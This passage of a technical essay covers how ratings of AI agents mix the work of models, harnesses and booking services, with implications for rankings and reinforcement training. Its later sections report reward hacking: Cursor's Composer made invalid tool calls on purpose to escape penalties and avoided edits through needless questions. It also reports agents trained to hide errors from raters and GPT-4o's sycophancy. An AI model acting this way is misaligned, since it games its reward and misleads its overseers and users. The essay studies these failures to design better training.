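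Arena's ranking comes from its own harness, so this could happen to its readers. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *How good is your harness?* found that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on simulated customer-service tasks in four versions of a harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three versions and by three tasks in the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one version, tied with Sonnet in another and came last in a third. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each version, once each, so a single task changes a score by nearly 7 percentage points, and luck could account for all of these differences between versions.

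In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Changing the harness changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but it changed the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A developer moving from Arena's harness to another should therefore expect costs to change more than success rates. Still, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were less than 1.5 points apart in October, so a change of harness could easily reverse their order.

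A model's contribution also depends on the task. In August, Arena split its ranking into code, chat and work. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall but third for chat, and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. About 69% of the tasks were work, some of them also counting as chat or code, so the overall score reflects what Arena's users ask for. A travel company would do better to start from the category closest to its own work, though none of the three is about buying things from an outside service.

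If Arena does begin to randomise harnesses, each model's treatment effect will be an average over the harnesses on the list. Adding a harness that suits Claude would then raise Claude's score even if the model had not changed. Publishing results for each pairing of model and harness alongside the average would let readers see when this happens.

### Models switched in the middle of a session

Arena normally keeps one model for a whole conversation, but it may switch models if a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken. Arena says it does this for reliability, which is fair to the user but complicates scoring. It hasn't said which model it credits or blames for the outcome of a switched session.

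Suppose a model gets 100 sessions. It succeeds in 80, fails in 10 and would have broken down in the last 10, so its true success rate is 80%. Arena switches those last 10 sessions to another model, which succeeds in six of them.

| How the company counts the 10 switched sessions | Score of the original model |
|---|---|
| Under the original model, with the final outcome | 86% |
| Under the replacement, or not at all | 89% |
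| As failures of the original model | 80% |

Counting the ten conversations under the replacement also hurts that model's rating, because they had already gone wrong before it took over. The last row is right if the original model caused the breakdowns, but if its inference provider was overloaded, the model is blamed for the provider's fault. Arena could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how often it switches each model and why.

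This kind of ranking usually can't separate a model's effect on ratings from its provider's, because all of a model's sessions go through the same provider. On 4 August, Arena changed its scores for two Cosmos3 image models to reflect the models' own service instead of fal.ai, another company that hosts them. The models' names in the ranking stayed the same.

### Errors that count against the model

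The signal based on Bash commands is meant to count only errors the agent caused, not faults in its environment. Arena at first used simple rules to decide whether a command had failed. These sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search result as a failure, and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. On 12 October, Arena replaced the rules with a language model that judges each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error.

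If a judge blames the model for 10% of the environment's faults, whichever model it is judging, every model looks worse but their order hardly changes. The ranking does change if the judge excuses some models more than others, and random assignment doesn't prevent this. Arena's research found that language models judging answers prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The same favouritism is possible when they judge the cause of an error, although that is a different task. According to Releasebot, Arena has used judges from several laboratories since 17 November for its separate Alignment Index, which covers deception and unauthorised actions, and flags a session only if most of them agree. Arena describes only a single judge for Bash errors.

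Arena has also fixed a selection problem in two of its signals. It originally measured steerability only on turns that followed a correction, and Bash recovery only in sessions with a failed command. Random assignment makes models comparable across all their sessions, but not across these subsets, because each model's own mistakes affect which turns and sessions are included.

For example, if model A makes a mistake in 10% of its turns and fixes half of them after a correction, while model B makes mistakes in 40% and fixes 80% of them, B scores higher on the old measure. But A's users are left with an unfixed mistake in 5% of turns, and B's in 8%. Arena said it changed the steerability score on 30 September for a similar reason, because a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The score now covers every turn that Arena can judge. The Bash signal, renamed Bash Reliability,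 now measures failures per command, so a session without failures counts in the model's favour.

Counting failures per command has a smaller flaw of the same kind. An agent that makes two errors in 20 commands has a failure rate of 10%, but one that makes the same two errors while splitting the work into 40 commands has a rate of 5%. The flaw may be larger for the approve button, since users who give up without pressing anything probably aren't counted.

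### Averages and weights

Until November, each score was relative to the average of all the models in the ranking, so a model's score could change when other models were added, even if its own success rate stayed the same. Three models with success rates of 70%, 60% and 50% would score +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth with 80% were added, the average would rise to 65% and the original three would drop to +5, −5 and −15. This may partly explain why GPT 5.5 fell from +7.5% in June to +6.35% in mid-August, by which time Arena had 49 models, up from 18 at launch, though new data could also have changed the score.

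Arena now anchors scores to a fixed set of established models. According to Releasebot, the reason is to keep a model's score from dropping merely because the field has improved. Arena still tells users on its help page, updated the same day as the announcement, that a new model can shift every model's score. The help page is probably out of date, since the announcement is more specific. Neither rule affects the gap between two models' scores in the same release, which is the figure a developer needs when choosing between them.

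The headline score gives every signal equal weight, a choice Arena does not justify. Even with equal weights, a signal on which models differ widely influences the ranking more than one on which they are nearly equal. Retiring a signal also changes the scores. Suppose two models differ by 10 points on each of four signals and are equal on a fifth, tool hallucination. Retiring tool hallucination widens their overall gap from 8 points to 10, although neither model has changed. A travel company that cares far more about finished bookings than about tidy commands should set its own weights, using the separate signals Arena publishes.

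### An experiment for a small team

A small company can run a similar experiment on its own agent and randomise the components that Arena leaves fixed. It should vary only those it could replace and has some reason to suspect. For the booking agent, that might mean two models and two booking services, which make four combinations. Adding two versions of the harness makes eight. If the team suspects the harness, testing one specific change, such as a shorter system prompt, takes less work than testing a whole new harness.

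The company's software should randomly choose the version of each component separately and record the choice, its probability and the versions of everything else. It is safer to assign each traveller to one combination for the whole experiment than to choose again for every session. A failed first booking may put the traveller off for good, as a bad first experience did many new eBay buyers, and that shouldn't count against the model used in the next session. The team then has to measure its sample size in travellers, not sessions.

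If a team splits travellers evenly between the services, half of them get the worse one. A team that already suspects Y is worse can send it only 20% of travellers and weight the results. The team will then need about 1.6 times as many travellers to measure the gap between the services as precisely, but fewer of them will miss their flights.

If 2,000 travellers are randomly assigned to four equally likely combinations, each combination should get about 500. The counts will usually fall between 460 and 540, so a group of 600 probably means that the software is losing travellers or sending them to the wrong combination. The team should then compare the groups on facts from before the assignment, such as each traveller's price limit, route and number of earlier bookings. It shouldn't expect equal numbers of messages or equal session lengths, since the components can affect those. It should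 also check what share of each group left a rating. If 10% of A's travellers rated and only 5% of B's did, the ratings alone can't give a fair comparison, and the team should look at an outcome recorded for every traveller, such as whether the booking service issued a ticket.

**Deciding how many ratings to collect.** Let p be the overall success rate, here 62.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ between two models at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs a total of about

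$$N \approx \frac{32\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

ratings. An interaction is a difference between two gaps, so it depends on four averages instead of two, each from half as many ratings. Detecting one of size *d* takes four times as many ratings as detecting a gap of the same size:

$$N_{\text{interaction}} \approx \frac{128\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

| What the team wants to detect | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| The 30-point gap between the services | 84 |
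| A 5-point gap between the models | 3,000 |
| A model's lead of 10 points with one service and 0 with the other | 3,000 |
| A lead of 7.5 points with one and 2.5 with the other | 12,000 |
| A lead of 6.25 points with one and 3.75 with the other | 48,000 |

The third row shows that an experiment large enough to detect a 5-point lead can also detect an interaction that wipes out the lead with one of the services. Milder interactions take far more data to detect, but they don't change which model to pick. If only one traveller in twenty leaves a rating, though, 3,000 ratings require 60,000 bookings. A small team can expect to find bad services quickly, but it may never collect enough ratings to tell two good models apart.

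Adding options increases the number of ratings needed, but more slowly for comparing models on average than for measuring every combination. With three models, three services and two harness versions, comparing the models on average still takes about 1,500 ratings per model, or 4,500 in total. Measuring each of the 18 combinations with the same precision takes about 27,000.

For success rates, the team needs only the averages and their margins of error. If it collects votes between pairs of agents instead, it can use LMArena's free *Arena-Rank* package to fit ordinary Bradley-Terry scores with confidence intervals. To score the components separately, it can use any logistic regression program with the columns of 1, 0 and −1 described above, plus a column for each interaction it wants to measure. It should also record cost and waiting time, because these can differ a lot between harnesses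 with similar success rates.

### Services that a company can't vary

When the team can't randomise the service, because only one company sells the ticket or the traveller insists on a particular site, it should still randomise the model. Every model will then be used with the same mix of services, so the comparison of models stays fair, though the results apply only to that mix.

Measuring the service is harder. The team can look for occasions when something other than the traveller or the model decided which service handled a booking. For example, an outage at X may push a day's bookings to Y. Comparing those bookings with ones made just before and after would give a rough estimate, provided that the day wasn't unusual in other ways. The team can also test the rest of the agent with volunteers instead of paying customers, using simulated replies from the service, half successful and half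 not. This shows how well each model handles a failure but not how often the real service fails.

If a service works with only one model, because the same company sells both, no analysis of the ratings can divide the credit between them. The team should list the two as a single entry under both names and compare that entry with the alternatives.

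## Training models on ratings that mix several components' work

A misattributed rating in a ranking misleads the ranking's readers, but one used in training changes the model, which then produces the sessions that people rate next. The harm depends mostly on whether the model's choices affect how often the faulty component spoils a session.

### When a service's failures only add noise

A developer who trains a model on ratings treats each rating as a reward, which we can write as

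$$R = M(a) + S + \varepsilon$$

where a is what the model did, M(a) is the model's contribution, S is the service's and ε is chance. REINFORCE, the simplest training method of this kind, changes the model after each session by an amount proportional to

$$g = (R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

Here π(a) is the probability the model gave to its action, ∇ log π(a) is the change to the model's weights that would make the action more likely, and b is a baseline, such as the average rating. Training makes the action more likely if its rating is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

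The service's part of the average update is the average of S∇ log π(a). If S is independent of the model's action, this equals the average of S times the average of ∇ log π(a), and the second average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to 1, so training can't make every action less likely at once. If the service fails equally often whichever action the model takes, the effects of those failures on training cancel out on average.

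Each training update still depends partly on whether the other components happened to work. Suppose an assistant looks up airline rules through a service that fails 30% of the time. Users approve 90% of the answers when the service works and 20% when it fails, or 69% overall. If the assistant always uses the service and training affects only its wording, the variance of a rating is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. The service's failures account for 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.103 of that. The company therefore needs about 1.9 times as many ratings to learn which wording users prefer as it would without that added variance, but with enough ratings it will get the right answer.

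### When the model decides whether to call the service

Now suppose the assistant can also answer from memory, and users approve 72% of those answers.

| | Answer using the tool | Answer from memory | Tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service works (70% of the time) | 90% | 72% | +18 points |
| Service fails (30% of the time) | 20% | 72% | −52 points |
| Average | 69% | 72% | −3 points |

Training on these ratings makes the model call the tool less often, even though the tool is better by 18 points when it works. To see why, let M(a) be the approval an answer would get with a working service. The service's contribution s is then 0 when it works and −0.7 when it fails, an average μ of −0.21, and it counts only if the model calls the tool. The service's part of the average update is now

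$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)\,\mu\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \mu\,\nabla P(\text{call})$$

where u(a) is 1 if the model calls the tool and 0 if it doesn't. Because μ is negative, this term lowers the probability of a call. The model's own contribution favours the tool by 0.18, the service's failures count against it by 0.21, and the difference is the −3 points in the table. More ratings would only make the result more certain.

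This is a bias if the company wanted to reward the model for its own work, but not if it wanted to please users with the service as it currently is.

### When avoiding the tool is the right lesson

Using the tool and answering from memory work equally well when the service fails about 26% of the time (0.18/0.70). If the service keeps failing 30% of the time, and the model can neither predict failures nor recover from them, users are better off with answers from memory. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) makes the general point that the best policy with unreliable tools may differ greatly from the best policy with reliable ones.

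But a model that can detect a failed tool call would do better to call the tool and answer from memory only if the call fails. This would earn 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 72 = 84.6% approval, minus any approval lost because of the wait. A model that has stopped calling the tool gets no practice at this strategy.

Models can learn to recover from tool errors if they encounter them in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested how a model trained only with working tools handled temporary errors. In 380 of its 808 failures (47%), the model made no further call, often telling the user that the tool seemed to have failed and to try again later. In nearly all the rest, it made a wrong call. Training with a variety of faults cut the failures to 702 and the share without a further call to 34.2%. These figures imply that the model gave up less often, in about 240 cases instead of 380, but made more wrong calls,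 about 462 instead of about 428.

Avoiding the tool becomes a problem when the model keeps doing it after the fault is fixed. Suppose an engineer repairs the service so that it fails only 5% of the time. Answers using the tool would then get 86.5% approval, 14.5 points more than answers from memory. If the company has finished training the model, this gap will last until someone retrains it.

If training continues, the model can recover, but slowly at first. With only two options, the average update to the model's tendency to call the tool is proportional to p(1 − p) times the tool's lead, where p is the current probability of a call. At p = 1%, the update is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, because the model calls the repaired tool in only one session in a hundred. But the new lead of 14.5 points is nearly five times the old deficit of 3, so returning from 1% to 50% would take about a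 fifth as many updates as the decline did. This estimate ignores chance, and a model that never calls the tool can't recover this way.

The closest experiment used a travel-planning benchmark. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at random during training, at rates of up to 10%, and then tested the models with tools that always worked. Mild failure rates did little harm, but models trained at the 10% rate performed clearly worse, even though the tools no longer failed. The result doesn't show whether these models had learned to avoid tools or had learned less because the rewards were noisier. The rewards also came from automatic checks, not from people.

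A low rate of tool calls may have causes other than outages. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined 370 difficult image questions that a trained model still got wrong with a zoom tool available. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them.

A developer can keep a model from avoiding its tools by making the reward depend on tool use, but the model can then lose reward when the tools fail. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read chest X-rays using diagnostic tools. If no tool gives a valid reply, for whatever reason, the main part of the model's reward is zero. During an outage, a correct diagnosis made without tools would earn almost nothing, even though the model could do no better.

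### How a reward model picks up a hidden failure

A reward model's input may include the conversation but not whether the service was working. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not in the reward model's input.

A reward model can still learn to use signs of the hidden cause. Suppose the airline-rules service failed in 300 of 1,000 sessions. The assistant apologised in 270 of those and in 35 of the other 700, and apologising had no effect on approval. Users would approve 28% of the answers with an apology and 87% of those without one. Apologies therefore predict low ratings well, so the reward model will give low scores to answers that contain them. If the company then trains the assistant on those scores, the assistant will stop apologising, but this will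 not make users any happier.

Whether people rate their approval of each answer or choose between two answers can even reverse what the model learns about the tool. Suppose people compare an answer that used the tool with one from memory, and always prefer the tool's answer when the service worked and the answer from memory when it failed. The tool wins 70% of these comparisons. A reward model that scores the decision to call the tool, without seeing the service's reply, will therefore favour the tool, even though approval ratings averaged 3 points higher for memory. This happens because a comparison records only which answer was preferred, so an 18-point advantage counts as much as a 52-point disadvantage.

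Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When people's choices depend on hidden context, the usual Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning against the others. This ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. This parallels the case in which a service's failures only add noise. The guarantee doesn't apply when the hidden context affects some options more than others, as when a failing service affects only the answers that use it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone, however many choices it has.

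As a diagnostic, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. From these ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A company could similarly look for a low r² among answers that used tools, though this would show only that something was missing, not what.

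The same paper suggests scoring answers by the low end of their predicted range. In one test, this reduced how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4% of cases. But it could make the airline-rules assistant avoid tools even more, because a tool that sometimes fails produces the widest range of ratings.

### Honest reports of failure

Raters can also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training on the judgements of people who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install the software. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they rate an empty log above one that shows an error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

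Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. If training finds the behaviour that looks best to raters, and that behaviour is not the best for them, then under the paper's assumptions it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the agent's results more than they would under the best behaviour, and the agent looks better for it. The other is overjustification, in which the agent does a worse job than it would under the best behaviour in order to make its good work visible. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the agent switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the points the mathematics predicted. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, training teaches the agent to "hide bad luck", meaning events outside its control. An outage at a booking service is bad luck of this kind.

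Training on users' ratings will therefore probably penalize honest reports of tool failures. People's dislike of whoever brings bad news also supports this prediction, but no study seems to have tested it with real users' ratings of a deployed agent. Lang and colleagues cite other experiments in which deceptive behaviour emerged from training with raters who had limited information or time, but those experiments don't isolate reports of tool failures.

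The danger is probably greatest when users can't check the result. If a lookup of baggage rules fails and the model answers from memory, the user may never find out. A traveller whose ticket never arrives will find out, so an agent that hides a failed booking benefits only if the traveller rates it before noticing.

Some reports of failure also deserve low ratings. In the *AgentRobustBench* tests, the errors were temporary, so a model that told the user to try again later had given up too soon. Training should discourage giving up early, but not honest reports of failure after the model has tried everything reasonable.

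If a company's logs show that a lookup failed and the answer doesn't mention it, the company can subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose users approve 72% of answers that omit the failure and 50% of answers that mention it, and the log check catches 80% of the omissions. If approval is worth 1, the penalty has to be more than 0.22/0.8, or about 0.28, for omitting the failure to earn less on average than mentioning it.

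### Training on live users' reactions

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how training on user ratings can weaken other parts of a model's reward. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

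Users' ratings also didn't reveal the problem before release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. If users reward flattery, their ratings can't serve as an independent check on a model trained with those ratings. OpenAI first reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, which is part of the harness, late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the old model the next day. Ratings from the hours in between covered the flawed model with corrective instructions, so they would be a poor guide to the model or the instructions alone.

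Cursor reported that discarding some sessions gave its coding model, Composer, a way to avoid penalties. Jackson and colleagues originally left out sessions in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would never receive a negative reward for doing so. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

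Unlike an Uber driver, who can't create traffic to escape a bad rating, a model can make a broken tool call to get a session discarded. REINFORCE weights each session by its rating minus a baseline, so discarding a session has the same effect on average as giving it a rating equal to the baseline. If the baseline is the average rating of 70% and the model has a 20% chance of approval on a hard task, an honest attempt would score 50 points below the baseline on average, while a broken call would count the same as a 70% rating.

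Cursor's fix is fair because the model writes its own tool calls. The same fix would be unfair if the model had made a valid call to a service that was down. But discarding those sessions would hide the service's failures. In the airline-rules example, the tool would appear to have 90% approval however often its service failed. If the service failed 80% of the time, training would still favour the tool by 18 points, even though users would approve only 34% of its answers, compared with 72% of answers from memory. A model that could choose between two services might even learn to send its hardest requests to the less reliable one, since sessions with a failure would be discarded.

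Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. As with tool avoidance, the model found a safer action and used it too often. A company that trains on users' reactions should therefore monitor how often its model calls each tool, as well as the model's ratings.

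In Cursor's comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. However, because Cursor can release a new model every five hours, even a fault that lasts only a day can affect training. Cursor tests for regressions before each release, but those tests would catch a model avoiding the tool only if they included tasks that need it.

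### Credit for each step

Common training methods give every part of a session the same credit. GRPO, for example, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Every word and tool call in an attempt then gets that attempt's score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on dividing credit more finely, most of them about agents.

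One approach estimates the expected rating after each step and credits that step with the change in the estimate. If the airline-rules assistant calls the tool half the time, its expected approval before it decides whether to call the tool is 70.5%.

| What happens | Expected approval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides to call the tool | 70.5% → 69% | −1.5 points |
| The service then works | 69% → 90% | +21 points |
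| Or the service then fails | 69% → 20% | −49 points |

The last two changes average out to zero, since 0.7 × 21 = 0.3 × 49. The service causes them, so a developer can leave them out of the model's reward. This removes most of the noise, but the model still loses 1.5 points for calling the tool, so it still learns to avoid calling it. Rewarding each step does help train what the model does after the call. If the model responds to a failure by answering from memory, expected approval rises from 20% to 72%, so that decision earns 52 points instead of being penalized along with the rest of a bad session.

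These values are hard to estimate without rerunning the session many times from each step. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, trains a separate model to predict them, and its developers report that this takes about an eighth as much data as rerunning. Another method, SWEET-RL, gives the separate model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. A travel company could similarly give it the booking service's error records, so that it could distinguish failures of the service from bad decisions by the agent.

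Other methods ask a language model to review a finished session and estimate what would have happened without a given step. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution. He also proves that the text of past sessions may not show even whether a step helped or harmed. Suppose a model calls a tool exactly when some hidden condition holds, which is half the time, and otherwise answers from memory. Users approve every answer. If memory would have failed in the sessions that used the tool, the tool helps. If the tool would have failed in the other sessions, using it everywhere would do harm. The records would be identical in both cases, so only a rerun with the other action could show which is true.

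Crediting each step can also correct misplaced praise. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes training a model to solve problems using code. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model also received credit for faulty tool calls in sessions that ended well, and it learned to tolerate such errors. With a modified method that accounted for tool errors, these errors kept decreasing as training continued.

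### A reward for each component

A developer who can change several components may want a separate reward for each. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train one reward function per component so that improving a component's own score should also improve the final result. For each component, the method works like this:

1. Run the system up to that component and save everything so far.
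2. Have the component produce two different outputs from the same input.
3. Continue the run several times from each output, and average the final scores.
4. Train the component's reward function to give the higher score to the output with the better average.

Optimas then changes one component at a time to raise that component's reward, and keeps the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test tasks. It also updates the reward functions along the way, because changing one component can change what helps the others.

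In tests on five systems, from product recommendation to code generation, Optimas beat the best competing method by 11.92% on average. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, it raised the score from 33.80 for the original system to 50.48, while the best competitor reached 44.90. Its reward functions picked the better of two component outputs 77.96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the outputs with 20 examples as a guide, did so 49.52% of the time, no better than chance. Judging a component's output by how it reads is therefore a poor substitute for testing its effect on the final result.

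The scores in these tests came from benchmarks with known answers. With users' ratings, a person or a reward model would have to rate the result of every rerun. A company also can't buy the same plane ticket ten times to get an average score. Even if it could, the average would include the booking service's failures, so Optimas would teach the model to avoid an unreliable service, just as ordinary training does. Changing one component at a time can also miss two changes that help only when made together, as with the flight search and the instruction that both added baggage fees.

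An older method from Amazon avoids reruns by filtering users' reactions. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted to improve the part of Alexa that interprets requests. They trained a program to predict users' dissatisfaction from only the information available to that part, and kept the cases it predicted with confidence. The idea is that if this information can't predict a failure, the part probably couldn't have prevented it. A second program learned corrections from cases where users rephrased a request and then got what they wanted.

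Of 2,000 requests across ten subject areas, the retrained part interpreted 367 better and 196 worse, and most of the rest were tied. But the filter can misclassify a service's fault as a fault in understanding. If every request to one music service fails, the service's name in a request is enough to predict that the user will be dissatisfied.

### Preferences about the whole system

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, take a different approach, which they call SysDPO. They train several components together on preferences between final results, because users can't judge outputs they never see. The method extends DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For a system of several components, the loss for each pair is

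$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_k \left[\log \frac{p_k(y_k^{w})}{p_k^{\text{ref}}(y_k^{w})} - \log \frac{p_k(y_k^{l})}{p_k^{\text{ref}}(y_k^{l})}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Component k produced the output y^w in the preferred session and y^l in the other. Each p is the probability of the output given what the component received, p^ref is the same probability before training, and β controls how far training can move the components.

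If a component received the same input and gave the same output in both sessions, its two terms in the sum cancel and it correctly gets zero credit. But a booking service that the developer can't train also has a term of zero, because its probabilities never change. If the service caused the preference and the model's wording happened to differ between the sessions, all the credit goes to the wording. SysDPO coordinates the components that a developer controls, but it can still train them on preferences that other components caused.

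Wang and colleagues first tested SysDPO on a language model that wrote three captions and an image generator that drew a picture for each. The pictures had to show a gradual change, such as a cat getting angrier.

| What they trained | Image sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both together | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from the language model, because the generator can't produce a sensible image sequence from bad captions. The experiment shows that joint training can improve coordination, but because an automatic scorer supplied the preferences, it doesn't show whether joint training can interpret people's complaints.

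In the second test, one small language model drafted an answer and another refined it. The system's answers beat the preferred answers in an existing dataset in 12.8% of comparisons before training, 16.6% after training each model separately, and 19.8% after training them jointly. With only 193 test questions, the gap between separate and joint training could easily be due to chance.

### Comparisons that hold the service fixed

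When comparing two answers, a developer can also use a simulator or recorded replies to make the service behave the same way for both. If both answers call the tool, this keeps one from winning just because the service happened to work for it and not for the other, so the developer needs only about half as many ratings to compare them.

It doesn't by itself stop the model from avoiding the tool. If the service works in 70% of the comparisons and fails in 30%, the tool still averages 3 points below memory. To change what the model learns, the developer has to change how often failures occur in training or what the model knows about them.

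| How the company trains | Tool's average lead in training | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as they come in | −3 points | To avoid the tool |
| Same service behaviour for both answers, failing 30% of the time | −3 points | To avoid the tool |
| Only sessions in which the service works | +18 points | To call the tool however often it fails |
| Failed sessions weighted to match a future failure rate of 5% | +14.5 points | To call the tool, which is right if the forecast is right |
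| The model can see whether the service is working | +18 when it works, −52 when it doesn't | To call the tool only when it works |

For the fourth row, the company would give each session with a failed call a weight of 0.05/0.30, or one-sixth, and each session with a successful call a weight of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. It can reweight its existing ratings once an engineer has repaired the service. It should weight sessions by the service's records rather than by whether the model's call succeeded, so that the model can't lower a session's weight by making a broken call.

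The last row is the best option if a reliable status check exists. The harness would add the service's status to the context, and training could then teach the model to call the tool when the service is working and answer from memory when it isn't. This would earn the same 84.6% approval as trying the tool and falling back on memory, without the wait for a failed call.

Simulation also has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A travel company could therefore use simulated outages to teach its model when to call, retry or give up on a service, and automatically check whether the model chose correctly. The company could reserve real travellers' ratings for things only they can judge, such as whether the chosen flight suited them.
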